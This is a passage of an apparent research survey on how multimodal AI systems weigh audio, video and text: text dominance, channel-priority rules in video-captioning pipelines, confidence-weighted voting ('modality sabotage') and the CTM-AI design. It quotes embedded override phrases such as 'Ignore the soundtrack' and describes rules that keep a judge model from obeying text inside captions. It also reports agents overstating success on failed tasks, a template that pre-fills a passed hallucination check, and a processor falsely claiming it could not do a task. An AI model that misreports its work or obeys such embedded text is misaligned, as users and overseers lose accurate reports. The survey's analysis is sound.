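The retrained language model chose the audio's answer in 74.5% of conflicts, yet it was right only 56.3% of the time when it had just the audio. It may have done worse on audio alone because the familiar format includes a transcript. It may also have learned a shortcut. In ALME's standard prompts, the warning about errors appears with wrong transcripts and not with correct ones. If Billa used the same prompts for training, a model could learn to reject the transcript's answer whenever the warning appears, without using the audio. Adding the warning to correct transcripts would test this.

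The gains also depended on language. In English, the retrained language model's TDR fell from 37.4% to 7.6%, but in Chinese it fell only from 56.9% to 49.8%.

Wang, Deng and colleagues had mixed results when they trained Qwen2-Audio on conflicts between audio and text. Its accuracy on everyday sounds rose from 1.5% to 42.1% when the description was false, but fell from 100% to 90.9% when it was true. On vocal sounds, which were not in the training data, accuracy with false descriptions rose only from 11.8% to 17.7%.

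A fix that needs no retraining worked in one study but had almost no net benefit in another. Cho and colleagues copied the audio tokens' vectors from late layers back into early ones, which raised the share of Qwen2-Audio's answers that followed the audio by 16 percentage points. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) repeated this on 300 ALME items rebuilt with a different synthetic voice, and the copying helped on 14 items and hurt on 12.

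### Newer models

Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o are several generations behind the leading models of December 2026, and Billa's figures may be of little use for judging those. Later tests include some newer models but use different prompts, so their rates aren't comparable with the TDR.

Qwen3-Omni, a newer and larger open model, still followed the false transcript on 75% of Gao and colleagues' English ALME items. Without the transcript, it answered 99% correctly. Their example prompt doesn't tell the model to trust the audio, which probably raises the 75% figure.

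Newer models aren't always better at resisting false text. In *DEAF*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models about the age or sex of the speaker in an audio clip after giving them a false written statement, such as "The elderly speaker reflects on their long life." Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly 52.2% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash only 30.6%, although human listeners made no errors on a sample of these clips. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that models trained to follow instructions more closely may also be more easily misled by claims in a prompt.

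False words can mislead a model even when they are part of the recording. *One Waveform, Two Stories* (2026) added spoken claims to recordings of other sounds. Qwen3-Omni identified 84.6% of the sounds without added speech. When a spoken claim pointed to a wrong answer, the model chose that answer 70.5% of the time. Some of the apparent preference for text may therefore be a preference for words over other sounds. An instruction to trust the audio can't resolve this conflict, because the sound and the false claim are both in the audio.

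## Written rules that rank the channels in video captioning pipelines

The instructions that Billa tested applied to one question at a time. Developers who caption videos for training data write similar instructions and apply them to as many as 100 million clips, so a rule that excludes a sound can remove it from a whole training set. A priority rule is a written instruction that tells a model which channel to trust or use first. Four teams have published their priority rules, which differ most when the sound and the picture don't match.

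### A ranking that changes with the caption

Vyas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing the Frontier of Audiovisual Perception with Large-Scale Multimodal Correspondence Learning*, train encoders that give a clip's picture, sound and captions similar vectors. For each clip, they need separate captions for the picture, the sound and the two together. A video captioner describes the frames, and two weaker audio captioners describe the sound. Another model scores how well each audio caption fits the recording, and the score becomes a label of high, medium or low confidence. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, then writes the three captions from these texts, without access to the clip.

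For the visual caption, video always ranks first. The prompt calls the video captions "your reliable source" and requires a caption from them even if the audio doesn't match, while using the audio is optional. For the audio caption, a high-confidence description of the sound overrides the video when the two clearly conflict, because whatever made the sound may be off camera. For the joint caption, Llama must always use the video, but it should also keep high-confidence audio that seems unrelated and note the possible mismatch.

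The worked example in the joint prompt breaks this last rule. The video captions describe a clogged drain, and the audio captions report splashing and people talking, both with high confidence. The sample answer leaves out the talking and includes no note. It also describes the water moving through the debris, which none of the input captions mentioned. A small model may well follow the example rather than the rule.

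The audio prompt has a different weakness, because it has Llama write a short summary from the video when no usable audio captions remain. This "audio caption" may describe nothing audible, but the encoder still learns to match it to the soundtrack. The researchers also use these captions to train the model that writes the next round of audio captions, so errors can spread.

In a blind comparison on about 50 recordings, the rewritten audio captions were better than those of one audio captioner 65.2% of the time and worse 6.5% of the time. Encoders trained on the rewritten captions found the right sound for a written description 30.3% of the time, against 26.8% with the better of the two audio captioners. They found the right video for a sound less often (31.6% against 36.1%). These tests cover the rewriting as a whole, so they don't isolate the effect of the ranking.

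### Isolation until the merge

*MOVA* (SII-OpenMOSS Team, 2026) presents an open model that generates video with sound. Separate models describe the picture, the speech and the other sounds in each training clip. The prompt for the picture limits the description to what is visible, forbids guesses based on audio or context, and requires "null" when there is no visual change.

MiMo-VL, the model that describes the picture, takes no audio input, so it is isolated from the sound whether or not it follows the instruction. The instruction can only discourage it from guessing what a scene would sound like. This isolation is stricter than the own-modality rule in the CTM-AI system, where each processor can read the others' reports.

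The null rule loses information, though, because a motionless kitchen and a black screen would both produce "null". The required output also includes a "hallucination_check_passed" field, which the template already sets to "true". A model that copies the template will report a successful check whether or not it made one.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model from OpenAI, merges the reports into one paragraph. According to the paper, this step includes a consistency check that resolves conflicts between sound and picture. But the published merge prompt contains instructions to write a fluent, vivid account that links events logically, with no mention of a consistency check or of which report should take priority.

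In the team's example, from a printer advertisement, the merged caption describes the narrator as "off-screen". The audio report suggests he was recorded in a studio, but none of the reports states whether he is on screen. GPT-OSS probably guessed right, but it had no frames to check. The team's account of the captioning includes no test of the isolation rule.

### Sound as support for the picture

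*AVTime* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to describe the events in a video and when they happen. The training captions come from Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, which receives the picture and sound of each short clip together and writes one to three captions. The prompt allows audio "only as supporting context when it clearly shapes the visible moment", so the model weighs sound against picture as it writes. Later steps filter out faulty timelines, convert the times and put the captions in order, but they don't restore any sound the captions omit.

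The same pipeline also uses sound to place cuts in the video. The sound of a siren or a door can mark the start of a new clip, and the captioner may then leave it out of the clip's description.

On a test of 300 videos, the larger trained model scored 44.3 out of 100 for describing what was visible at a given time and 14.3 for describing what was audible. The rule may contribute to this gap, but it can't be the whole cause, because the model had a gap before this training. Qwen3-Omni-Instruct, the model it was built from, scored 14.9 for visuals and 1.9 for audio, so training improved the audio score by a larger factor than the visual one.

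One of the trained model's failures looks like what the rule would produce. In a video of a woman standing alarmed in a subway station as an approaching train rumbles loudly, the model describes her turning her head but leaves out the rumble. Wu and colleagues tested the effects of their dataset and training reward, but not of the captioning rule. They also inspected 100 annotations by hand and found no errors, although they might not have counted a sound left out on instruction as an error.

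### Labels for what was seen and heard

*GenAV-1.5M* (Kushwaha, Sojitra and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to analyze each clip and another to write its caption. Qwen3-Omni processes the picture and sound, sorts what it finds into audio-visual, audio-only and video-only groups, and flags sounds whose source is ambiguous. A text-only Qwen3 model then turns these notes into a caption, preferably of 12 to 35 words, with instructions not to assign a sound to a source without support. The group labels stay with the clip as metadata, which can still record an event that the caption omits.

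The pipeline still ranks events by giving priority in its captions to prominent events that are both visible and audible, and including others only where relevant. It applies a stricter ranking before captioning, when Qwen3-Omni rejects a clip if the sound it was collected for has no matching visible source. This check removed about 3.35 million of the roughly 6.4 million clips that reached it, some because the sound was missing altogether.

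The researchers showed 17 people 20 clips and asked which of three captions best matched both sound and picture. Participants chose the GenAV caption 68.9% of the time, and captions from two earlier datasets 24.0% and 7.1% of the time. The study tested the finished captions rather than the labels, and GenAV's captions tend to be longer than the others. The clips came from VGGSound, a collection built around visible sound sources, so the result provides little evidence about off-screen sounds.

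### A glass breaks off screen

In an invented clip, a kettle sits on a stove in a tidy kitchen. Nothing moves, and no glass is in view. Halfway through, a glass breaks off screen. The table gives captions that would fit each set of instructions if every model perceived the clip correctly, followed its prompt and assigned high confidence to the sound.

| Pipeline | Caption that fits the instructions | The breaking glass |
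|---|---|---|
| Vyas and colleagues, visual caption | A kettle stands on a stove in a tidy kitchen. | Lost |
| Vyas and colleagues, audio caption | A glass shatters. | Kept |
| Vyas and colleagues, joint caption | A kettle stands on a stove in a tidy kitchen. A glass shatters, though the sound may not belong to the scene. | Kept |
| *MOVA* | In the background, a glass shatters. | Kept, but the kitchen is lost |
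| Wu and colleagues | A kettle stands on a stove in a tidy kitchen. | Lost |
| Kushwaha and colleagues | A kettle stands on a stove in a tidy kitchen as a glass breaks out of view. | Kept, if the clip gets that far |

Vyas and colleagues pair the visual caption with the picture and have a separate caption for the sound, so leaving the glass out of the visual caption does no harm. Wu and colleagues write only joint captions, so if the glass is left out, the event is lost entirely.

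Filters could remove this clip before anyone captioned it. The MOVA team train only on clips with speech. Kushwaha and colleagues discard videos with little motion, and would also reject this clip if breaking glass were its target sound. If a cook were chopping carrots beside the stove and chopping were the target sound, the clip could pass, with the breaking glass labelled audio-only.

The cook also makes it easier for a language model to invent a visible glass. In their joint prompt, Vyas and colleagues tell Llama to "be generous in finding plausible connections" between sound and picture. A glass is plausible in a kitchen, and Llama has no frames to check, so it could write that the cook knocks one off the counter. GPT-OSS could make the same mistake when it links events in the MOVA pipeline, although its prompt includes a helpful example of a glass shattering "in the background".

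Under the rule from Wu and colleagues, the caption might mention the glass if the cook flinched, because the sound would then help explain a visible action. Qwen3-Omni has the frames and could recognise that no glass is visible, but it might still guess one from the sound. The audio-only label is the most direct protection, since it shows the caption writer that the source wasn't visible. If Qwen3-Omni wrongly labels the glass audio-visual, however, the writer has no way to correct it.

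*AVSCap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps sounds from disappearing in another way. Its visual description leaves a placeholder wherever there is a sound, and the merge fills it from a separate audio description. Each sound has a numbered tag, and the pipeline discards any caption in which a tag is missing or repeated. This would have caught the missing talking in the drain example. Another check requires each sound to appear in a sentence with its visual context, linked by a word such as "while". "While the cook chops carrots, a glass breaks" would pass, but a caption that says the glass breaks on the counter might pass too, even if it broke elsewhere, because the checking model has only text.

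Captioning models miss sound effects most, with or without a priority rule. On the AVSCap benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro's captions covered 79.8% of the speech but only 27.8% of the sound effects. The AVSCap team's own model covered 69.5% of the speech and 30.8% of the sound effects.

### Evidence and instructions

All these rules help a model decide which description of the clip to believe or include. They don't cover whether it should obey words inside a channel. In the MOVA team's printer clip, the display reads "Please close the ink access door to continue." The picture is excellent evidence of what the display shows, but the request is meant for the person changing the cartridge, so the merged caption rightly quotes it as part of the scene. A captioner should also quote, rather than obey, a kitchen sign that reads "Ignore the soundtrack."

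Wu and colleagues include this distinction in their scoring prompts. The model that judges captions must treat them as untrusted data and ignore any instructions inside them, even though the captions are the evidence it is judging. The MOVA merge prompt has no such warning, although the reports it combines can contain on-screen text and a speaker's exact words.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives no authority by default to instructions inside images, audio, file attachments, quoted text and tool outputs. A model should treat these instructions as information unless a user or developer grants them authority, for example by telling a coding agent to follow a project's README file. If a speaker in an attached recording says "ignore the pictures", the model should therefore treat the words as a record of what was said and not follow them.

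Having the authority to instruct a model doesn't make a person's factual claims true. A developer can tell a model to caption only the picture, and the model should comply even if the soundtrack is more informative. But if a user insists that a crash on the soundtrack was a slamming door, the recording may still contradict them.

A rule about authority also doesn't protect a model from false statements. The fake reports that Akbasli and colleagues put into brain scans could mislead even a model that refuses every instruction inside an image, because it could still believe a sentence there that reports a tumour.

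## A confident wrong channel in a voting system: modality sabotage

A priority rule sets in advance which channel a pipeline should trust. In a voting system, each channel instead gives its own answer with a confidence score, and the answer with the highest total score wins. A channel that is wrong but very confident can therefore override the others and make the combined answer wrong. *When One Modality Sabotages the Others* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls this modality sabotage.

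They tested voting on emotion recognition with three collections of clips: MER, MELD (scenes from a sitcom) and IEMOCAP (actors in seated conversations). Four model instances, called agents, judge each clip. One processes text, one audio and one vision, and the fourth, the joint agent, receives all three. Either GPT-5-nano or GPT-4o-mini, two small OpenAI models, serves as all four agents.

### Describing a clip without naming the emotion

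The agents receive only text, which other models produce from each channel. Whisper transcribes the speech. Qwen-Audio describes the pitch, loudness, tempo, voice quality and articulation, with instructions not to use the spoken words or name an emotion. For vision, OpenFace measures facial muscle movements, the pipeline picks a frame where they peak, and GPT-4 Vision describes the visible face, posture, gestures and setting without attributing a state of mind.

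The neutral wording keeps these models from answering the question themselves. If Qwen-Audio wrote "an angry voice", the audio agent would only have to repeat it. Leaving out the spoken words also prevents the transcript from being counted again as audio evidence.

However, a single frame can't show a smile fading, and the strongest expression in a clip may not be typical of it. The audio prompt doesn't list laughter or sobbing, so a description could omit them. "Loud, fast and high-pitched" fits both anger and delight. Zhang, Kim and colleagues cite research that links the sound of a voice to how aroused the speaker is, and facial expressions to how pleasant the feeling is. So a confident mistake about the voice may begin with the description.

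*An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (Rashno and Zulkernine, 2026) compresses the sound even further. Its acoustic agent receives five numbers for each stretch of speech: average pitch, variation in pitch, loudness, speaking rate and the length of the pause before it. A laugh and a sob could produce similar numbers.

### Adding the scores

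Each agent lists possible emotions with scores from 1 to 100. The pipeline adds the scores for each emotion and converts the totals to shares:

s(y) = Σ_m w_m·S_m(y), p(y) = s(y) / Σ_y′ s(y′)

S_m(y) is the score that agent m gives to emotion y, or zero if the agent doesn't list it. The weight w_m is normally 1.

Suppose a speaker is sad but has a loud, tense voice. These scores are invented:

| Agent | Sad | Neutral | Anger |
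|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Vision | 45 | 40 | 0 |
| Audio | 5 | 0 | 95 |
| Joint | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 135 |

Anger wins with 40% of the points, and the true answer, sad, comes second with 36%. Halving the audio agent's weight reverses the result, and sad wins by 117.5 points to 87.5. Sad would win with any audio weight below 5/6.

The audio agent's vote isn't enough for anger to win, though, because sad would win 100 to 95 without the joint agent. The joint agent receives the same description of the voice as the audio agent, so some of its 40 points for anger may count the same evidence twice.

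### Potential and successful sabotage

To decide whether an agent is confident, Zhang, Kim and colleagues take the largest share of its own points that it gives to any one emotion:

c_m = max_y S_m(y) / Σ_y′ S_m(y′)

Potential sabotage occurs when a channel's leading answer is wrong and its c_m is at least 0.70. The sabotage is successful if the combined answer is that same wrong answer. In the example, the audio agent meets both definitions, with a share of 0.95. The joint agent is also wrong, but its share of 40/60 = 0.67 is below the threshold.

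The researchers don't claim that a successful saboteur caused the error, because several agents may support the same wrong answer. In the example, removing the audio agent's votes changes the result to sad, but so does removing the joint agent's. They therefore focus on potential sabotage, which includes errors that the other channels outvoted, and treat it as an upper bound on a channel's tendency towards overconfident errors. Repeating the vote leaving out one agent at a time would test influence more directly and would take little computation once the scores exist, but they report no such test.

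Oddly, the confidence formula gives an agent that lists only anger, with a score of 30, a share of 1, so the agent counts as fully confident. An agent that scores anger at 90 and sad at 60 gets a share of 0.6 and doesn't count as confident.

### What happened in practice

The table compares the joint agent alone with the combined vote. "Top 2" and "top 5" are the share of clips in which the right emotion was among the two or five emotions with the most points.

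| Clips and model | Joint agent alone | Vote, top 1 | Vote, top 2 | Vote, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MER, GPT-5-nano | 38% | 33% | 62% | 97% |
| MER, GPT-4o-mini | 35% | 23% | 52% | 85% |
| MELD, GPT-5-nano | 27% | 36% | 58% | 92% |
| MELD, GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 45% | 64% | 90% |
| IEMOCAP, GPT-5-nano | 28% | 29% | 47% | 76% |
| IEMOCAP, GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 24% | 43% | 72% |

Voting clearly helped on MELD. Elsewhere it made little difference or lowered accuracy, by as much as 12 points on MER with GPT-4o-mini.

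Zhang, Kim and colleagues take the high top-5 figures as a sign that the right answer often remains among the top candidates when channels conflict, and could be recovered. But the standard version of MER has only six emotion labels, so a random ranking would put the right one in the top five 83% of the time, barely below GPT-4o-mini's 85%. The top-2 figures are more convincing, since a random ranking would reach only 33% on MER and 29% on MELD, which has seven labels. GPT-5-nano ranked the right emotion second in 29% of MER clips, nearly as often as it ranked it first, but that doesn't establish that a confident wrong channel caused the right emotion to rank second.

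Each agent also rated the quality of its own input, noting problems such as a garbled transcript or a hidden face. Using these ratings as the weights w_m did not improve accuracy overall and sometimes lowered it. On MELD, top-1 accuracy fell by 8 points with GPT-5-nano and 2 with GPT-4o-mini. On IEMOCAP, it fell by 5 points with GPT-5-nano and rose by 1 with GPT-4o-mini.

One likely reason is that a clear recording can still be misleading. Suppose the audio agent in the example rates its input at 0.95. The text agent rates its input at 0.80 because a few words are garbled, the vision agent gives 0.70 because the face is half turned away, and the joint agent gives 0.85. Anger now wins 124 to 93, and its lead grows from 15 points to 31.

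With GPT-5-nano, audio was the main saboteur and text contributed most to correct answers. This fits the sentiment systems discussed earlier, which were much more accurate from words alone than from the voice alone. The researchers link each collection's weaknesses to its material. For example, MER has noisy transcripts, and the exaggerated expressions in MELD's sitcom scenes can mislead the vision agent. They didn't compare ways of describing the sound, so the audio errors could come from the voices, from Qwen-Audio's descriptions or from what GPT-5-nano inferred from those descriptions.

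### Making a score mean the same in every channel

Adding scores makes sense only if a score of 95 means the same thing from every agent. Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. If the audio agent is right half the time when it reports 95, its 95 should count for no more than a calibrated 50 from the text agent. CTM-AI selects one processor's report by its score, so it also needs scores that are comparable across processors.

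*Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of several models, including GPT-4o-mini, on questions about images. On the MMStar benchmark, GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 19 percentage points on average. Its confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in only 62% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. The probabilities the model assigned to its answer tokens were slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, at 66%, but differed from its accuracy by 44 points on average.

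The researchers then used labelled examples to combine stated confidence and token probabilities into a corrected score. For the larger GPT-4o, this cut the average gap on MMStar to 8 points, from 22 for stated confidence. The corrected score was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, at 73% compared with 74% for token probabilities alone. A correction like this could stop an audio agent from overstating its confidence in general, but it might still be as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

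Calibration learned on one channel may not carry over to another. *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter model trained to estimate how likely a statement is, given text, audio or video. When trained only on text, the model had a mean squared error against human estimates of 0.224 for audio and 0.162 for video. Training on all the channels reduced these errors to 0.084 and 0.078. The human estimates came from only four annotators and covered ten topics.

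An alternative is to ignore what agents report about their own reliability and measure it. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, give models practice questions with known answers and set each model's weight in proportion to exp(L), where L is the average log-probability it assigned to the correct answer. Confident errors lower L sharply. Suppose an audio agent gives the correct emotion 95% on half the practice clips and 5% on the rest, while a text agent always gives it 50%. Then:

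- Audio: L = (ln 0.95 + ln 0.05)/2 = −1.52, and exp(L) = 0.22.
- Text: L = ln 0.50 = −0.69, and exp(L) = 0.50.

The audio agent gets 44% of the text agent's weight. If the vision and joint agents had the same weight as the text agent, "sad" would win in the original example.

Zheng and Zhang tested the method only on written questions. With seven models of mixed ability on a difficult exam benchmark, it scored 87.8%, compared with 84.2% for a majority vote and 88.0% for the best single model. Its main benefit over the best model was fewer confident errors, meaning wrong answers with more than 70% confidence. It made them on 1.8% of questions, compared with 3.3% for the best model and 5.0% for the vote.

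Larger models can also be badly overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 estimate how likely it was that they had completed programming tasks. When they had failed, 62% of their estimates still put the chance of success at 70% or more. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026), a test of 15 leading models, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

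### When confident agents debate

The agents in the sabotage study vote without reading one another's answers. In a debate, agents can read one another's answers and revise their own, so the audio agent might drop "anger" or persuade the others to adopt it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, examined 100 failed debates between models on text and image tasks. In 65%, the agents reinforced one another's mistakes, and in another 17%, the right answer came up but the final step didn't select it. Because the sample included only failures, it doesn't show how often debate helps. Batra and Thukral (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found that debate on written questions slightly improved accuracy over an initial majority vote. But it also raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with having each model reconsider alone. A reviewer who treats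 agreement as a sign of accuracy would miss those errors.

In *DREAM*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) try to undo harmful persuasion when agents debate about images. They measure an agent's uncertainty in each round by the average negative log-probability of the words in its reply. If uncertainty in the last round exceeds its lowest earlier value by more than half the standard deviation across rounds, the system restores the agent's answer from the round with that value. Adding this step raised average accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points in three models.

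The threshold offers less protection against random variation than it seems to. In a two-round debate, the standard deviation is half the difference between the rounds, so any rise in uncertainty triggers the rollback. The method also assumes that the more certain answer is the better one. If the audio agent first answered "anger" with high certainty and then changed to "sad" with lower certainty, the rollback would restore "anger".

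In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that, in a simplified model of debate, giving more weight to confident answers moves agents towards the truth on average if confidence correlates with correctness. They also trained small text models to state calibrated confidence and use it in debate. On school mathematics questions, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 84.7% with ordinary debate, 90.8% with a majority vote and 91.0% with the trained debate, so most of the gain from training came from undoing the harm done by ordinary debate. On difficult science questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6 points higher with the trained debate than with a majority vote.

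### Flagging, down-weighting and human review

Potential sabotage can't be used directly to flag errors in a live system, because identifying it requires the true label. The system could instead flag a clip when one channel is very confident and the others favour a different answer. In the invented example, this would correctly flag the audio. But if the speaker were making a sarcastic remark in an angry voice, the same pattern would appear even though the audio was right. Always giving audio less weight would therefore fix the error in the first clip but introduce one in the second.

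*To Fuse or to Drop?* (2026) proposes choosing, for each clip, between the combined prediction and a single channel's prediction. This avoids a fixed penalty for audio, but the system still has to determine which channel to rely on.

Disagreement can also help decide which clips a person should check. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) calculates a conflict score between words and voice. In one clip, loud background music led to a wrong answer, but the conflict score was high enough to flag the clip for review. In another, the system confused laughing and crying, but both channels pointed to the same wrong answer, so the score was too low to flag the clip.

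The final confidence score can stay high even when a channel is missing, as Moayedikia points out in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026), so keeping the individual votes as well would help a reviewer. In the invented example, a reviewer could see that anger won almost entirely because of the voice, then listen to the recording.

Rashno and Zulkernine also have each agent cite the frame, time span or words behind its claim. Software checks that a frame cited for a facial expression contains a face, and that reported pitch, loudness and speaking rate are within 15% of fresh measurements. These checks could catch an expression invented for a frame that shows only slides, but not an agent that reports the loudness correctly and wrongly infers anger from it. A language model also checks whether the cited evidence supports the claim. The researchers run the checks only on predictions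 they already know to be wrong, and use the results to improve the agents' prompts. This raised F-scores by 0.6 to 2.2 points over the unrevised pipeline.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues tested only two small models on one kind of task, so audio may not be the main source of sabotage in other systems. Emotion labels are also partly a matter of judgment. If most annotators thought a speaker was sad but some thought she was angry, a confident prediction of anger could count as sabotage just for matching the minority. Questions with a definite answer, such as whether a glass broke, would give a clearer measure of how often a confident channel leads the vote to a wrong answer.

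## Separate processors told to trust their own channel: the CTM-AI system

In CTM-AI, which Yu and colleagues released in May 2026, the processors exchange findings over several rounds, unlike the agents in the sabotage study. The system then answers from a single report. Each processor follows an own-modality rule, a written instruction to put evidence from its own channel above the other processors' reports.

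The design comes from the Conscious Turing Machine, a mathematical model of consciousness by Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum, who also worked on CTM-AI. In that model, many specialised processors compete to place one piece of information in a small shared workspace, and the winning piece is sent to all of them. No central manager assigns the work. The team says it aims to build a practical system, not a conscious one. They also tested the design on software tools and websites, but separate processors receive picture, sound and words only in the sarcasm and humour tests.

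### One round, step by step

For the deadpan joke from the talk, CTM-AI would use one processor each for the muted video, the soundtrack and the transcript. All three are copies of the same model, usually Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small Google model. Each has to answer the full question, "Is the speaker joking?", from its own channel.

A round has four steps:

1. Each processor writes a response and one or more questions for the others. It also scores its own response from 0 to 1 for relevance, confidence and surprise, where surprise means how far the verdict departs from the literal reading.
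2. The system computes s = relevance + confidence + 0.2 × surprise for each report and draws one report at random. The probability of drawing report i is exp(s_i/T) / Σ_j exp(s_j/T), a formula known as softmax. The lower the temperature T, the more often the highest score wins.
3. If the selected report's score exceeds a threshold, the process ends there. Otherwise the system broadcasts the report by adding it to every processor's notes.
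4. The other processors answer the selected report's question. A processor whose answer scores high enough gets a link to the one that asked, and linked processors then answer each other's questions.

The next round starts with the longer notes. At the end, a parser, which is another call to Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, turns the last selected report into "Yes" or "No". The parser receives only that report, so the laughter affects the answer only if the audio report wins the last draw or the winning processor has taken the laughter into account.

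The published descriptions differ in some details. According to the project page by Yu and colleagues, the system can simply take the highest score when there are few processors. For links, the paper's algorithm compares a score with an adjustable threshold, while its appendix compares relevance alone with a cutoff of 0.8.

### The own-modality rule

The prompt for sarcasm and humour contains the rule "Your PRIMARY evidence should come from your own modality." Processors may use the other reports as supplementary context but must "not let them override clear evidence from your own analysis". A processor with strong evidence should keep its position even if the others disagree.

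The rule guards against a mistake spreading through the broadcast. Suppose the audio processor misclassifies the laughter as booing and its report wins the first round. The other two processors receive that report with a request to "reason further" from it. If both adopt it, all three reports in the next round depend on one misheard sound. The rule gives a processor that has found a clear pun in the transcript grounds to keep its own interpretation. This offers some protection against modality sabotage, but the same instruction applies to a processor that is confidently wrong.

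This rule tells each processor to put its own channel first, whereas the captioning rules rank the channels. The system therefore has to use the scores to settle disagreements between processors.

The rule also doesn't specify what a processor should do when its channel lacks the relevant fact. The video processor in the example has only slides. It could adopt the audio processor's verdict because it has no clear evidence against it, but the laughter would then seem to have support from two channels. It could treat the absence of visible amusement as evidence against a joke. Or it could report that the frames don't show the speaker's face. The rule allows all three responses, but only the last tells the other processors what is missing.

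Yu and colleagues give a sitcom example in which a processor did change its answer. In the first round, all three processors were unsure whether a remark was sarcastic. The text processor's report that it needed more context won and went to the others. The video processor replied that one character looked shocked and another was shirtless in the kitchen. In the second round it leaned towards sarcasm but requested information about the sound. After the audio processor described the speaker's tone, it correctly concluded that the concern was genuine.

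This is how the rule should work when a processor's own evidence is weak, but it doesn't show that the exchange improved the answer. For sarcasm, the parser is instructed to answer "No" if a report is uncertain, so the text processor's first report would also have produced the right answer.

### The face that no frame showed

The failure that Yu and colleagues describe is on a clip from UR-FUNNY, a collection of TED talk clips in which the system has to judge whether a punchline is humorous. The clip's video frames didn't show the speaker's facial expression. From the second round on, every processor generated the question "What is the facial expression?" None could answer it from the frames, but the system kept forming links to get the information, and its final answer was wrong.

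Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to the incomplete video, which misled the system, and to the excessive number of links. The prompts may also have contributed, because they require processors to write a fixed number of questions each round, even if they need nothing more. That instruction includes the sample question "what is the facial expression of the person", which the processors may have copied. They also repeated earlier questions despite an instruction not to. The algorithm has no step for marking a question as unanswerable, and once a link forms, it stays for the rest of the clip.

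The links may be more a symptom than a cause. Three processors can form only three pairs, so an excess of links means that nearly every processor was consulting every other, which was common on this dataset. With up to four rounds, UR-FUNNY clips averaged 2.6 links, compared with 1.5 for the sarcasm clips. Accuracy on both datasets rose as rounds and links increased. More rounds can help when another processor has the missing fact, but they can't supply a face that the frames don't show.

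The system may not have needed the face. According to *ICYM2I* (2025), UR-FUNNY's labels come from the "(Laughter)" marks in the transcripts, so a clip is labeled humorous when the audience laughed. A speaker's expression is indirect evidence of laughter. If the soundtrack included the laugh, the audio processor received better evidence than any view of the face could have provided.

### What "the face is not shown" scores

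CTM-AI's scoring instructions penalise a processor for reporting that a fact is missing, though Yu and colleagues don't connect them to the failure. A response gets zero for relevance if it "says 'I cannot answer'" and zero for confidence if it says "I don't know". Taken literally, both rules apply to "I can't tell, because the face is not shown". The processor may be certain that no face is visible, but the confidence score covers only its verdict on the joke.

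A high relevance score requires a clear verdict and specific cues. The video processor can meet that standard with cues that have little to do with the question, such as a plain slide and the absence of a smile.

Here are invented scores for the clip from the talk. The video processor has the scores listed in the prompt as typical of a solid but unexceptional analysis.

| Report | Relevance | Confidence | Surprise | Total score |
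|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video: no sign of amusement, so not a joke | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.26 |
| Audio: the audience laughs, so a joke | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.66 |
| Text: a plain statement, so probably not a joke | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.86 |

At a temperature of 1, the chance of selecting the video report is e^1.26 / (e^1.26 + e^1.66 + e^0.86) = 3.53/11.15, or 32%. If the video processor instead reports that the face is not shown, and that report scores 0, the chance falls to 1/(1 + 5.26 + 2.36), or 12%.

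The honest report improves the system's answer in this example by raising the audio report's chance of being drawn from 47% to 61%. The same draw determines both the verdict and what the system broadcasts. A low score for the honest report makes sense for choosing a verdict, but it leaves only a 12% chance that a broadcast will tell every processor that no face is visible. The information is unlikely to spread through links either, since an answer with zero relevance can't form one, so the other processors can keep sending queries about the face.

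This makes the many links in the UR-FUNNY failure puzzling. If the processors had answered "not visible" and scored themselves as instructed, those answers would have created no links. Perhaps some processors inferred an expression from the words or the voice, or rated "not visible" as highly relevant despite the instructions. In either case, a link wouldn't indicate useful information.

The scoring instructions may also encourage guessing, because they are in each processor's prompt when it writes its response. The scores don't train the model, so this effect can come only from the prompt. But the model may already tend to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation reward models for guessing rather than admitting uncertainty.

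A report of absence can also be selected in the draw. If the text processor abstained as well, with a score of 0, only the audio report would contain evidence, but it would have just a 72% chance of being selected. A majority vote with abstention would always follow it. Taking the highest score would fix this, but it would also always select an overconfident report when there is one.

Discouraging "I cannot answer" makes sense because models sometimes give this answer too early. In one of the team's tool tests, the processor responsible for making a QR code reported that it couldn't make one, without ever calling its tool. The prompt for websites handles this better by telling processors to explore the site first and to reply "N/A" if the information doesn't exist. A video processor could similarly check every frame and then report "no face visible" in a separate field, which the system would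 broadcast without entering it in the competition.

### Doubt becomes "No"

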